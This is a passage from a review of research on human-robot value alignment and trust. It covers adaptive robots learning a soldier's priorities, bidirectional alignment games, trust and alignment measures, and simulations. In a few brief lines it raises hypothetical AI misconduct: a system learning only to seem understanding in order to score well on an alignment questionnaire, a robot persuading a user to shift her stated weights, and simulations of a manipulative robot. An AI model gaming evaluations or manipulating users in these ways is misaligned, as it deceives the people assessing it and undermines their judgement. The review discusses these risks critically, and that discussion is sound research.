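Neither experiment had the same people work with both an adaptive learner with a uniform prior and a fixed robot with informed weights, so we can't compare the two directly. Average trust was 0.73 and 0.71 for the fixed robots in the first experiment and 0.65 for the adaptive learner in the second. This is only weak evidence that a good guess about the average person works better than starting with a uniform prior and learning over 40 sites, because the experiments had different participants and may have differed in other ways.

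The informed prior also had unusually favourable conditions, because the people who supplied the data and the people who took part in the test came from the same university population and did the same task. Bhat and Shi expect personal adaptation to matter more among people who differ more, or in tasks where most people don't share the same preference. Their participants' average ages were 22.6 and 21.4, and nobody could get hurt. An experienced soldier might weigh health and time very differently from a student playing a game, so the exact starting weights from this study shouldn't be used in a real robot.

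The smaller study, of 12 engineering students, found a similar pattern. Participants agreed most often with the adaptive learner and reported the most trust in it in a questionnaire after each mission. For average trust during the mission, only the difference between the adaptive learner and the non-learner was significant. These results may not be independent evidence, because Bhat and colleagues were still collecting data when they reported them, and the 12 students may be among the 24 in the later experiment. The paper with the simulation also reports data from those same 24 people.

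### Learning in both directions

The soldier could also try to learn the robot's weights while the robot learns hers. She could then tell whether the robot had misunderstood her, and correct it. Yuan, Gao and colleagues (2022), in *In situ bidirectional human-robot value alignment*, studied this with a computer game in which a person commands three robot scouts.

The scouts have to find a safe path across a 20-by-20 grid that they can only partly see. Along the way, they can also pursue four goals: saving time, investigating suspicious devices, exploring the map and collecting resources. The commander receives a weight for each goal, and one goal may matter far more than the rest. The scouts don't know these weights and start by giving each goal 25%. In each round, each scout proposes a route, and the commander accepts or rejects it.

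The scouts learn from the commander's answers by assuming that she tends to accept routes that serve her important goals. If she accepts a route towards a suspicious device, they raise the weight on investigating devices and lower the others. They also assume that she is trying to teach them. With three proposals, she has eight possible combinations of answers, and they assume she chose the one most likely to move their estimate towards her true weights. Yuan and colleagues compare this to ordinary conversation, where someone who says she likes warm coffee probably doesn't mean hot coffee, because she could have said "hot".

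Yuan and colleagues have the scouts propose the route that is best by their current estimate of the commander's weights. If all three routes ignore the devices, the commander can see that the scouts give the devices too little weight. The scouts could learn faster by proposing the routes that would reveal the most about her weights, but Yuan and colleagues decided against this because the scouts' estimates are often least certain for those routes. Proposing them could make the scouts look unreliable and hide their current estimate.

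The analysis covered 135 students, 45 in each of three groups. The first group saw only the proposed routes. The second also saw a short reason, such as that a route was among the best 1% for saving time. The third saw all of this plus a fuller explanation of the route's expected benefits and drawbacks and of how the scouts' weights were changing.

Yuan and colleagues measured alignment by comparing the scouts' ranking of the goals with the true ranking. Their measure is 1 for identical rankings, 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for opposite ones. The scouts reached about 0.2 with the group that saw only proposals, 0.4 with the group that saw short reasons and 0.5 with the group that saw full explanations. If no goals are tied, 0.2 means the scouts put 60% of the pairs of goals in the right order, and 0.5 means 75%. The difference between the last two groups wasn't significant. The advantage of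 explanations appeared within the first quarter of the game.

The scouts used the same learning method in every group, so explanations must have led people to give more informative answers. People who received full explanations estimated the scouts' weights significantly more accurately than those who received short reasons, but the scouts learned about equally well from both groups, so people's ability to understand and correct the scouts may not explain the improvement. The short reasons may have helped by telling people which goals a route would serve, so that they could judge it correctly. Yuan and colleagues suggest that people may have been too busy to use the extra detail in the full explanations, or that accepting and rejecting routes gave them too few ways to express what they had learned from it.

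People who saw only the proposals didn't get better at estimating the scouts' weights during the game. Watching a robot's choices may therefore teach a teammate very little about its values. Full explanations helped a lot, but games with them averaged 32 minutes instead of 21.

Trust didn't differ significantly between the groups, even though the scouts understood some groups' goals much better than others. The scouts always reached their destination and were unlikely to make a catastrophic mistake, and Yuan and colleagues suggest that explanations therefore had little effect on trust. This may explain the apparent contradiction with Bhat and Shi's second experiment. In Bhat and colleagues' simulation, too, mismatched weights reduced trust only slightly when the risk was low.

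Yuan and colleagues removed 13 people as outliers, which could make the differences between groups look clearer than they were. They also didn't test whether better alignment improved the scouts' performance. Participants worked from weights they had been given, and a soldier who has never put a number on her own priorities might answer less consistently.

### Knowing what the robot believes

To teach the robot well, a person needs a reasonably accurate idea of what it currently believes. If the scouts give saving time a weight of 40% and the commander's true figure is 25%, she should try to lower it. If she mistakenly thinks the scouts' figure is 10%, she'll try to raise it instead. Li, Shi and colleagues point out in *Belief-Driven Value Alignment for Human-Robot Collaboration* that earlier methods often assumed people could read the robot's beliefs directly. Their method models the person's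 guess about those beliefs and updates the guess from the history of both partners' actions.

The method reportedly aligns the robot's values with its teammate's better than three established methods do in two simulated tasks. It stops working if the person's choices are too random, because the robot can no longer distinguish between sets of weights. The method also represents people as formulas, so these results don't show whether a real person tracks a robot's beliefs this way.

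Partners can also learn about each other by swapping jobs. Nikolaidis and Shah called this cross-training, after a practice that human teams use. In the search task, the soldier could advise on a few sites while the robot chose. Her advice would show the robot her weights more clearly than her usual answers do, because she wouldn't be reacting to what it had just recommended. She would also see which of her recommendations it was inclined to reject.

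### Talking about values

A robot might seem aligned without learning anything about its teammate. In *If They Disagree, Will You Conform?*, Pusceddu, Abbo and colleagues (2025) had 17 students and researchers at Ghent University work with two talking robot heads. One robot, which they called value-aware, described pictures by linking them to human life. When shown a picture of a parent and child, it said it was wonderful to have someone taking care of you. The other robot talked about things like the pastel colours. In a separate task, participants chose which of two words best fitted a set of images, heard each robot's choice and could then change their answer.

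Fourteen of the 17 participants correctly identified the value-aware robot, and on average they rated it as more loyal. They didn't rely on it significantly more. The percentages in the paper correspond to these counts:

| Who disagreed with the participant | Answers changed |
|---|---|
| Only the value-aware robot | 3 of 106 |
| Only the other robot | 1 of 98 |
| Both robots | 15 of 66 |

A difference of three changed answers to one is too small to show whether people would follow one robot more than the other in the long run. The effect of both robots disagreeing is much clearer. But Pusceddu and colleagues deliberately picked images that both words fitted about equally well, so participants lost nothing by changing an answer.

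The value-aware robot also never learned what its partner cared about. It expressed opinions that most people would find pleasant, but its partner's might have been quite different. The study therefore tests whether sounding thoughtful about values changes people's decisions, not whether sharing their values does. The loyalty ratings are still a reason for caution, because if a robot can seem more loyal just by describing pictures warmly, its friendly manner doesn't show a soldier that it weighs safety as she does.

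### Adaptation can look unpredictable

In Bhat and Shi's first experiment, people intended to rely less on the adaptive learner than on the robot that didn't learn. Bhat and Shi suggest that even small adjustments may have made the adaptive learner seem less predictable, and research on teamwork finds that people need to be able to predict what a teammate will do. Suppose the soldier has learned that her robot recommends armour when the chance of a threat is above 40%. If the robot lowers that threshold to 30% after she rejects its advice, its next recommendation might suit her better but still surprise her.

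The explanation is plausible, but Bhat and Shi didn't measure how predictable people found the robots. The difference it is meant to explain was also the only significant one among the seven main measures in that experiment. If there were no real differences and the measures were independent, at least one would still come out significant about 30% of the time. In the second experiment, where the adaptive learner had more to adjust, people intended to rely on it more.

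If unpredictability turns out to be a problem, the robot could announce each change. A short message such as "I now recommend armour above 30%" would let the soldier object if the new threshold was wrong. Yuan and colleagues' scouts did something similar in their full explanations, which improved people's understanding of the robots' weights without raising their trust. The robot could also wait until the end of a mission to adopt new weights. Its thresholds would then stay predictable while the soldier was relying on them, but any errors would take longer to correct.

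### Choices can reveal weaknesses

*An Analysis of the Interaction Between Intelligent Software Agents and Human Users* objects to software inferring people's values from their behavior, because people don't always act on their considered goals. The software can't distinguish learning to meet someone's needs from learning about her weaknesses, and she may not have one consistent goal for it to infer.

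Towards the end of a long patrol, the soldier might stop using armour because she's tired of waiting for it. A robot that treats this as evidence about her values will lower its estimate of her health weight and start advising against armour. She may then follow that advice because she trusts the robot, and under the acceptance rule this would lower the estimate slightly further. The rule allows for random mistakes, which tend to cancel out over many sites, but tiredness pushes her choices the same way every time.

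She could avoid this by telling the robot her weights directly. Andriella, Rezzani and colleagues (2026), in *Responsible Personalisation*, call this customisation and note that it can be more transparent because the user makes the change herself. It also takes effort and some confidence with the settings. Bhat and Shi's participants did something very similar when they set a slider between health and time before each mission, but Bhat and Shi used these answers to score performance, not to set a robot's weights. A fourth robot that took its weights from the slider would have shown whether inferring them was worth the effort.

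The slider might not be a better guide to people's values than their behavior. People may say that health matters most and then take risks whenever they are under time pressure, and it's not obvious whether the robot should follow what they say or what they do. It could at least ask them when the two differ.

### Personalisation and other people's values

Andriella and colleagues list several risks of robots that adapt to individuals, including loss of autonomy, biased models of the user, manipulation and privacy violations. They based their account on earlier research and on workshops and debates with experts, and did not measure how often these problems occur. They also cite studies in which people found physical robots more persuasive than computers, which would make a poorly adapted robot harder to ignore.

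Some of these risks apply to the search task. If the robot uses students' preferences to guess those of an older soldier, its informed prior can become a biased model of her. A stored estimate of her health weight is also a record of how much danger she accepts, and she might not want her commander to see it. If the robot increasingly recommends what she was going to do anyway, she may stop hearing objections that would have made her reconsider.

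Bhat and colleagues raise a more basic doubt about whether one person's values are the best ones for the team's task. The soldier may accept a risk that is too great for her unit, or spend time on armour that another squad is waiting for. *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment* (McKinlay, De Vos and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 172 papers and concluded that alignment is an ongoing process that must express people's values and balance conflicting demands from different groups.

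The conflict appears once the team has two people. Suppose one soldier has a health weight of 0.8 and the other 0.55. A robot that averages them gets 0.675, which gives it a threshold of about 48%. It will recommend armour when the chance of a threat is 50%, which the second soldier will think is wrong, and advise against it at 40%, which the first will think is wrong. Learning more about either soldier won't fix this. They have to agree on a threshold themselves, or let the robot use a different one for each of them when they enter separate buildings.

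## How trust, alignment and team performance are measured

In Bhat and Shi's second experiment, people trusted the adaptive robot more and followed its advice more often, but team performance didn't clearly improve. Bhat and Shi measured trust with a slider, reliance by counting how often people accepted advice, and performance as a weighted sum of health and time. Each measure can change for reasons that have little to do with trust or teamwork.

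The review *Advancing Human-Machine Teaming* (2025) sorts such measures by whether they describe the person, the machine or the team. Measures of the machine are largely objective and easy to reproduce, while measures of the person rely heavily on subjective judgements. Trust is an attitude, so researchers have to ask people about it or infer it from their behaviour.

### Asking people about trust

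Rezaei Khavas and colleagues report that Muir, an early researcher on trust in automation, found that definitions of trust between people didn't suit machines. On her questionnaire, people rate how predictable and dependable a machine is, how much faith they have that it will cope in the future, and how much they trust it overall.

The average of these answers can be misleading. The soldier might rate her robot as highly predictable because she knows it always drives to the nearer object, but have little faith that it will find the bomb. Her average could be the same as for a robot she finds mediocre in every respect.

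In questionnaires on reliance intentions, people report what they would do, such as whether they would give the robot an important task without being able to monitor it. Their answers are closer to reliance than trust ratings are, but they are still predictions, and people may have no other option when the time comes. *Sensitivity of Self-Report Measures of Trust in Human-Autonomy Teaming* (2025) also raises the concern that surveys written for human teams or ordinary automation may miss what is particular to human-machine teams.

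A questionnaire at the end of a mission may mostly reflect how the mission ended. Ratings after every trial show how trust changed, and researchers can summarise them as the area under the trust curve, which adds up trust over the whole interaction. If one soldier rates her trust at 0.9, 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3 after four sites, and another gives the same ratings in reverse order, the areas are equal, even though the first soldier may be about to stop using the robot and the second has just come to trust it.

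Asking people to rate their trust frequently may also change it. Someone who has to move a slider after every failure might pay more attention to failures. Sensors don't interrupt people, and Rezaei Khavas and colleagues describe a model that combines facial expressions, voice and heart rate with people's own ratings. But a soldier's heart rate could rise because of gunmen rather than the robot.

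### Inferring trust from behaviour

Counting how often people follow advice seems more objective, but they may agree with the robot without trusting it. Suppose two soldiers each search 40 sites with an advising robot:

| | First soldier | Second soldier |
|---|---|---|
| Sites where she would have made the advised choice anyway | 36 | 20 |
| Other sites where she followed the advice | 0 of 4 | 12 of 20 |
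| Total agreement | 36 of 40 (90%) | 32 of 40 (80%) |

The first soldier agrees with the robot more often, even though she ignores it completely. Researchers can measure the robot's influence on her only at sites where the two would have chosen differently. To find those sites, they can ask for her choice before showing her the advice, then count how often she switches. The drawback is that people may stick to a choice once they have stated it.

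Hegemann, Gordon and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Scale For Value Alignment In Human-AI Interaction* that records of accepted suggestions can't show why people accepted them, or whether the suggestions reflected what matters to them. Researchers also need to measure how often people follow correct advice separately from how often they follow incorrect advice. Someone who follows all the advice has a perfect agreement rate, but her trust is badly calibrated if a fifth of it is wrong.

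The control proportion, which measures how much control the person left to the robot, has a similar problem. Conlon and colleagues calculated it from the number of moves the robot and the person each made. Suppose each covers ten squares of the map. If both drive efficiently, the control proportion is zero. If the robot wanders and needs 30 moves to cover its ten squares, the result is (30 − 10) / (30 + 10) = 0.5, so it looks as though the person trusted the worse robot more. Counting time instead of moves has the same flaw if the robot is slow. Counting the distance covered towards the goal would avoid it.

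The proportion also gives every move equal weight. A person who takes over only at the edge of a crater may have made just two moves out of 20, but those two matter most. Conlon and colleagues add that the measure relies on the robot's ability staying fixed, so it may be unsuitable for a robot whose ability changes during the task.

### Testing whether a robot shares a person's values

In *Validating metrics for reward alignment in human-autonomy teaming*, Sanneman and Shah (2023) tested measures of alignment between two partners and found two underlying factors. Feature alignment is how closely the partners agree on which features of a task matter, such as health and time, and how much each one matters. Policy alignment is how closely the actions they would choose match.

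Two people with similar priorities can agree on fewer choices than two people whose priorities differ more. In the armour task, people with health weights of 0.75 and 0.8 have nearly the same priorities, but their thresholds for using armour are 33% and 25%. They therefore disagree whenever the chance of a threat is 30%. People with weights of 0.6 and 0.85 have less similar priorities, but they make the same choices if every site has a threat level of either 10% or 90%.

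In *Value Alignment Verification*, Brown, Schneider and colleagues (2021) propose a short test of a robot's choices, similar to a driving test, that a person could give to any robot. They call a robot aligned if, from any starting state, the value of its behaviour is within a tolerance ε of the best achievable, measured by the person's own reward weights. When ε is zero, the robot must behave optimally by those weights, although its own weights can differ.

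Suppose the soldier's health weight is 0.8 and sites have threat levels of 10%, 30%, 60% or 90%. She would go without armour only at the 10% sites. For a robot to make the same choices, its health weight has to meet these conditions:

| Chance of a threat | Soldier's choice | Condition on the robot's health weight |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | No armour | Below 0.91 |
| 30% | Armour | Above 0.77 |
| 60% | Armour | Above 0.63 |
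| 90% | Armour | Above 0.53 |

Any weight above 0.77 also satisfies the last two conditions, so the soldier can drop them and check only that the robot prefers no armour at 10% and armour at 30%. Brown and colleagues remove redundant conditions in the same way in more complicated tasks. In one small simulated world, they could verify any robot that met their assumptions with two questions about which of two routes it preferred.

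If the soldier accepts small mistakes, a robot with a weight of 0.75 can pass too. It goes without armour at 30%, where she loses 2.4 points on average instead of the 2 she would lose with armour. The extra 0.4 is within a tolerance of 0.5. A robot with a weight of 0.55 fails because it also goes without armour at 60%, where she loses 4.8 points on average instead of 2.

Brown and colleagues show that a person can test a robot's alignment exactly if they can ask about its weights, rewards, utilities or preferences between routes. Asking only which action it would take can't prove exact alignment. A robot with a weight of exactly 1 / 1.3, or about 0.77, is indifferent between armour and no armour at 30%, so it might answer "armour" during the test and go without it on the street. A robot that valued nothing could also pass by luck, because every action would be equally good to it.

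The proof also requires that the robot consistently maximises a reward that is a weighted sum of features the person knows about. If her reward includes the time she spends in the open and the robot has no such feature, a test of health and armour time won't detect the gap. Brown and colleagues reply that robots can learn to detect when their features don't explain a person's choices and ask what is missing.

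People also have to know their own weights, or express them through choices. In a driving simulation, Brown and colleagues built tests from answers about which of two trajectories was better. When a program with known weights gave the answers, the best tests classified every robot correctly, and one needed only six questions. In a pilot study where real people gave the answers, the test was 72% accurate. This figure doesn't separate aligned robots that failed from misaligned robots that passed, and the soldier would be much more worried about the second mistake.

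### Asking people whether a robot shares their values

A human teammate usually can't inspect a robot's reward weights, so Hegemann and colleagues developed a questionnaire about how aligned the robot seems to that person. People rate its 13 statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Eight statements cover value understanding, such as whether the system "knows why I prefer a certain action". The other five cover value manifestation, which is how well the system's behaviour reflects the person's values. For example, one is about whether it "led me away from what I wanted".

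The manifestation statements are all negative, so researchers subtract each answer from 6. They then average each group of statements and take the mean of the two averages as the total. If the soldier answers 4 to every statement, her understanding score is 4, her manifestation score is 2, and her total is 3. She feels understood but objects to what the robot does. Hegemann and colleagues recommend reporting both scores, since the total alone doesn't show this difference.

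The researchers started with 1,429 statements from earlier questionnaires, cut them to 274, and then used ratings from seven experts to reduce these to 106. About 600 people then each rated one of six scenarios, including a household robot and a self-driving car. Statistical analysis of their answers produced the two groups of statements, and the same structure fitted the answers of a new sample of about 260 people well. Answers within each group were also consistent, with a Cronbach's α (a standard measure of consistency) of about 0.9 for both.

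In a further check, 658 people saw either a self-driving car make a careful or risky left turn, or a chatbot's travel plan for the right or wrong London. The careful car scored higher than the risky one by 0.81 standard deviations on manifestation and 0.24 on understanding. For the travel plans, the differences were 0.96 and 0.45.

These comparisons show that people's ratings respond to bad behaviour, but they don't show that people distinguish bad values from incompetence. The chatbot that sent someone to London, Ontario, instead of London, England, mainly made a factual mistake, although it also ignored the user's wish to save money. The manifestation score correlated at 0.67 with ratings of the system's reliability and competence. A better test would compare two equally competent robots with different reward weights.

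The wording of the statements may also have helped create the two groups. All the remaining understanding statements are positively worded and all the manifestation ones are negatively worded, and people often respond differently to positive and negative wording whatever the subject. Hegemann and colleagues removed the only positive statement originally in the manifestation group because it fitted poorly. A version with positive and negative statements in both groups would show whether the distinction remains when the wording is balanced.

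Participants watched videos or read conversations instead of working with the systems, so the questionnaire still needs testing with real teams. Hegemann and colleagues also warn that a system trained to get high scores might learn only to seem understanding. They recommend combining the scores with measures of behaviour.

### Scoring a team whose members disagree

A performance score needs weights as well. Suppose a team searches the same ten sites in one of two ways, and counts the mission as a success if it loses fewer than 30 points:

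| | Careful mission | Quick mission |
|---|---|---|
| Health loss | 10 | 40 |
| Time loss | 60 | 10 |
| Total for a health weight of 0.8 | 20 (success) | 34 (failure) |
| Total for a health weight of 0.55 | 32.5 (failure) | 26.5 (success) |

With these weights, the two soldiers can agree on everything that happened and still disagree about which mission succeeded. A researcher who scores both missions with equal weights is also judging how much health is worth.

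Bhat and Shi scored each person by her own weights. This method accounts for these differences, but a person's score can improve just because her weights change. If the robot persuaded the first soldier to lower her health weight from 0.8 to 0.55, her loss on the quick mission would fall from 34 to 26.5, even though the mission itself went the same way. Researchers should therefore record people's weights before the mission, as Bhat and Shi did.

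The stated weights may still be wrong. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh et al., 2025) proposes checking a reward function by comparing its ranking of possible outcomes with the person's own. The careful and quick missions tie at a health weight of 0.625, so a weight of 0.55 favors the quick mission. If the soldier sets her slider to 0.55 but says she would prefer the careful mission, the slider doesn't reflect her preferences and shouldn't determine the score.

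Totals also aren't comparable between people, because different weights give different best possible scores. Researchers can instead measure how far each person falls short of her best option, as Brown and colleagues do for robots. If these are the only two missions available, the quick one falls 14 points short for the first soldier, and the careful one falls 6 short for the second. Even then, 6 points may matter less under one person's weights than under another's. Reporting health and time separately at least lets readers apply their own weights.

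### What pooled studies show about trust

A meta-analysis combines the results of many studies to estimate an average effect. An earlier one on trust in robots found that factors related to the robot mattered most, followed by the task and environment, and then the person, according to Rezaei Khavas and colleagues. *Evolving Trust in Robots*, by Hancock and colleagues, updated that work in 2021. Kalluri (2026), in *Agent-Based Simulation of Trust Development in Human-Robot Teams*, gives its average correlations with trust as follows:

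| Factor | Correlation | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Robot's performance | 0.60 | 0.54 to 0.65 |
| Robot's other attributes | 0.45 | 0.37 to 0.52 |
| Person's ability | 0.27 | 0.17 to 0.36 |
| Person's characteristics | 0.22 | 0.14 to 0.30 |
| Team | 0.27 | 0.15 to 0.38 |
| Task | 0.17 | 0.07 to 0.27 |

The robot's performance correlates most strongly with trust, but a correlation of 0.60 accounts for only about 36% of the variation. The ranges for the person, team and task overlap so much that the earlier ranking of people below the environment now seems doubtful. Kalluri gives two totals for the studies, 69 and 142, so the exact figures should be read with some caution.

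The 0.45 estimate combines transparency with other attributes of the robot, including its predictability and humanlike features. Two meta-analyses of robots' social cues by Xu et al. (2023) found small effects overall, although facial expressions and movement could have medium to large effects on trust and on people's sense of being with a social partner. This is a risk for calibration, because an expressive face could raise trust in a robot whose camera is broken.

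*A meta-analysis of vulnerability and trust in human–robot interaction* examines how trust relates to what people stand to lose, which many studies overlook. The variables in its sample had a positive effect on trust on average, but this average combines too many different variables to help a designer choose a display.

A high correlation between trust and robot performance doesn't show that people's trust is well calibrated. People might expect a robot that succeeds 60% of the time to succeed 85% of the time, and one that succeeds 80% of the time to succeed 95% of the time. Their trust rises with performance but is too high for both robots.

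### Simulated people

Kalluri used the 2021 correlations to build and test a simulation of human-robot teams. In each of its main scenarios, five simulated people worked with five robots for 2,000 steps, or about 33 hours. Trust, scored from 0 to 100, rose when people saw robots succeed and fell when they saw them fail, with failures counting 1.5 times as much as successes. Robots could also influence trust by communicating.

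Four of the eight factors Kalluri tested had correlations with trust inside the ranges from the meta-analysis: the robot's reliability, transparency and communication, and the person's general tendency to trust. The correlations were too weak for the robot's warmth and the person's expertise and experience, and too strong for working together. The model ranked the factors in roughly the right order.

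This is weaker support than it seems, because Kalluri also used the meta-analysis to set how fast trust changes. The comparison is therefore partly a test of the model against its own source. Transparency, warmth and communication also shared a target of 0.45, although that figure is an average for a mixed group of attributes.

The simulation also missed the benchmark of about 1.5 that Kalluri cites from the meta-analysis for the ratio of trust lost to trust gained. The simulated ratios ranged from 0.07 to 0.55 across the scenarios. Kalluri attributes the low ratios to failures being less frequent than successes and to the robots' ability to repair trust. Frequency can't be the whole explanation, because the ratio was still only 0.53 when robots were 30% reliable. At that reliability, a robot fails at 70 tasks out of 100, so if each failure counts 1.5 times as much as a success, the losses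 should be 3.5 times the gains. Something other than frequency must have raised trust or reduced the losses.

Kalluri's most striking result is that trust was highest with the worst robots and lowest with the best. But the scenarios also started at different levels of trust:

| Scenario | Robot reliability | Initial trust | Final trust | Change | Tasks completed successfully |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
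| Baseline | 70% | 50 | 58.6 | +8.6 | 50.8% |
| Trust recovery | 90% | 20 | 38.2 | +18.2 | 63.8% |
| High workload | 70% | 50 | 61.4 | +11.4 | 50.9% |
| Unreliable robots | 40% | 70 | 73.2 | +3.2 | 33.4% |
| Optimal | 82% | 50 | 62.6 | +12.6 | 57.0% |

Trust rose most with the most reliable robots and least with the least reliable ones, so differences in initial trust probably explain most of the surprising final ranking. To test whether unreliable robots can earn more trust than reliable ones, Kalluri would need both groups to start at the same level of trust.

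When Kalluri varied one factor at a time, communication explained 20% of the variation in trust but only 1% of the variation in task success. In this model, raising trust seems to do little for the team's work, so the results don't much support Kalluri's suggestion that transparency and communication might improve performance by raising trust.

The simulation shows only what follows from its assumptions, for example that trust needn't fall overall when people lose it faster than they gain it. Whether real people would keep trusting robots that fail most of the time would have to be tested with real people. Guo and colleagues' simulations of a manipulative robot had the same limitation.

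### Online, virtual and physical robots

Experiments with real people vary in how closely they resemble a soldier's work. Online studies can recruit hundreds of people and control exactly what they see. Virtual missions add movement and time pressure, while physical robots add weight, noise and sometimes danger. Rezaei Khavas and colleagues list a robot's physical presence among the factors that affect trust and note that models of trust in ordinary automation often leave it out.

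When Chen and colleagues' table-clearing robot took people's trust into account in planning its actions, people intervened less often over the wine glass, both online and in person. The reduction was larger in person, but that test had only 20 participants, too few to show whether the robot's physical presence explained the larger reduction.

Small groups are a general weakness of physical-robot studies. With ten people in each of two groups, researchers have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 1.3 standard deviations, which is very large. With 100 in each group, they have the same chance of detecting a difference of about 0.4 standard deviations. Researchers who find no effect in a physical-robot study may therefore have missed one that they would have detected in a larger online study.

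Wortham and colleagues' display for R5 improved people's understanding of the robot about equally on video and in person, but only the video experiment showed a clear increase in how many people thought the robot was thinking. Results about what people understand may transfer between video and in-person studies more easily than results about how they see the robot, although two experiments with different participants can't establish that.

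Online and virtual studies are probably least reliable when the question involves danger. Conlon and colleagues' participants risked only part of a bonus payment, and Kox and colleagues' participants risked only a failed virtual mission. Someone who lets a robot drive towards a crater on a screen might not follow the same robot into a building with gunmen. Researchers can't put people in that much danger, and using a physical robot in a safe laboratory doesn't solve the problem. They could study soldiers during their existing training exercises, where mistakes have real consequences and the robots are the ones the soldiers will use.
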